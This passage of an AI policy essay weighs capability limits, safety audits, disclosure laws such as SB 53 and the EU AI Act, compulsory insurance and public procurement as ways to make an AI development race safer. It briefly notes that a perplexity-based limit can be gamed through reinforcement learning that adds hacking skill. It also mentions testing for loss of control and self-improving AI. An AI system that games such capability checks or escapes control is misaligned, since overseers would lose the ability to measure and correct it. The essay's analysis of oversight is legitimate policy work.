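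The Accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan uses his racing model to test a case in which the Accord leads every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the companies also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, because safer development makes waiting less worthwhile. With a common limit on capability research, the same safety effort would cut the chance to about 4%. The figures deserve little weight, because the first scenario leaves no computing for customers, which no real company could accept. But the reasoning is sound, since audits can make a race safer without reducing the reward for winning it.

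A common limit on research would need inspectors who could see how each company used its computers, since a company that secretly exceeded the limit would gain a lead. It would also need protection under competition law. Even the regular meetings that the Accord's signatories plan to hold to set safety standards may raise competition concerns. Gan notes that American guidance weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint standards case by case, and he suggests treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. In his model, companies would slow down as much as under a common limit if they all published every capability finding immediately, because nobody could get ahead, but foreign rivals could also read the findings.

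On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI capability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

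Jared Kaplan replied four days later in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software, or at hacking, without improving its predictions of text. Customers pay for those skills, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving them through reinforcement learning and would have a commercial reason to do so. The limits could use a range of tests instead, but companies would then argue about every test.

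Existing laws apply equally to rival companies, but they mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers may rewrite the framework if they publish and explain the change, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about seven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at October's pace. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

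The European Union's AI Act is much stronger. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that they restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic at the same pace.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that America should also go beyond disclosure by requiring outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and by letting the government block releases that fail. His November essay adds speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. After the Pentagon dispute, it is easy to imagine officials using the power to block releases against a company they dislike. To prevent this, Amodei would confine the power to those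 four risks and write in protections against political favouritism. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly a court could hear an appeal, since a few months off the market could do most of the damage to the company.

### Insurers and buyers

Compulsory insurance would make a company pay now, through premiums, for part of the cost of a disaster. Shareholders would otherwise escape most of that cost. But an insured company has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that insurers can counter it by charging riskier companies more, making policyholders pay part of each claim, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

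Trout expects the most benefit from insuring catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the product, because customers already punish companies for products that harm them. This is also where pressure from business customers is weakest. But insurance can fail in several ways:

- Insurers may charge too little in order to win business from one another.
- They may reward paperwork, or encourage clients to hide information that could be used against them in court.
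- Policies may cover routine losses and exclude catastrophes.
- A developer may use a "captive", an insurer it owns itself, which leaves the risk where it was.

To avoid these failures, Trout proposes a legal requirement to insure that covers only catastrophic risks and bans pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. Ideally, the few leading developers would jointly own one specialised insurer, so each would have a reason to worry about the others' carelessness. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious commercial interest in the idea.

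The price of insurance would probably change few decisions. In the earlier example, an early release earns $5 billion and carries a 0.2% chance of a $10 trillion accident. If the law required $50 billion of cover, a fair premium for that risk would be $100 million, and the company would still release the model. Actual cover has been far smaller. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and one of its sources put the figure much lower.

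An insurer would have more influence if the law banned releases without insurance and the insurer could refuse coverage until the developer fixed a problem. The insurer would then be acting as a regulator, and would have to judge a risk with almost no history of claims. Trout looks for precedents in how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks.

Governments could instead license private bodies to inspect models. Amodei's June proposal allows for this, and the discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) includes audits by "independent verification organizations". A developer could then tell an impatient customer that it was waiting for a certificate its rivals also needed. If developers choose and pay their inspectors, though, lenient inspectors will get the most work. The government would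 have to check the inspectors' work and withdraw the licences of those who did it poorly. Paying inspectors from a shared fund would also help.

Public buyers can ask for safety without a new law. A health service, for example, could refuse to buy from any developer that won't name who can stop a release or show that the stop has worked in a test. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures attach such questions to military budgets too. They would let the details be kept secret where necessary, but not the existence of the records.

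Governments can use purchasing to remove safeguards as easily as to add them, as Hegseth did when he ordered that every military AI contract include "any lawful use" language. Terms set by a legislature would be harder for one official to reverse. But they would still cover only a small share of sales at a company like Anthropic, unless banks and other large businesses copied them into their own contracts.
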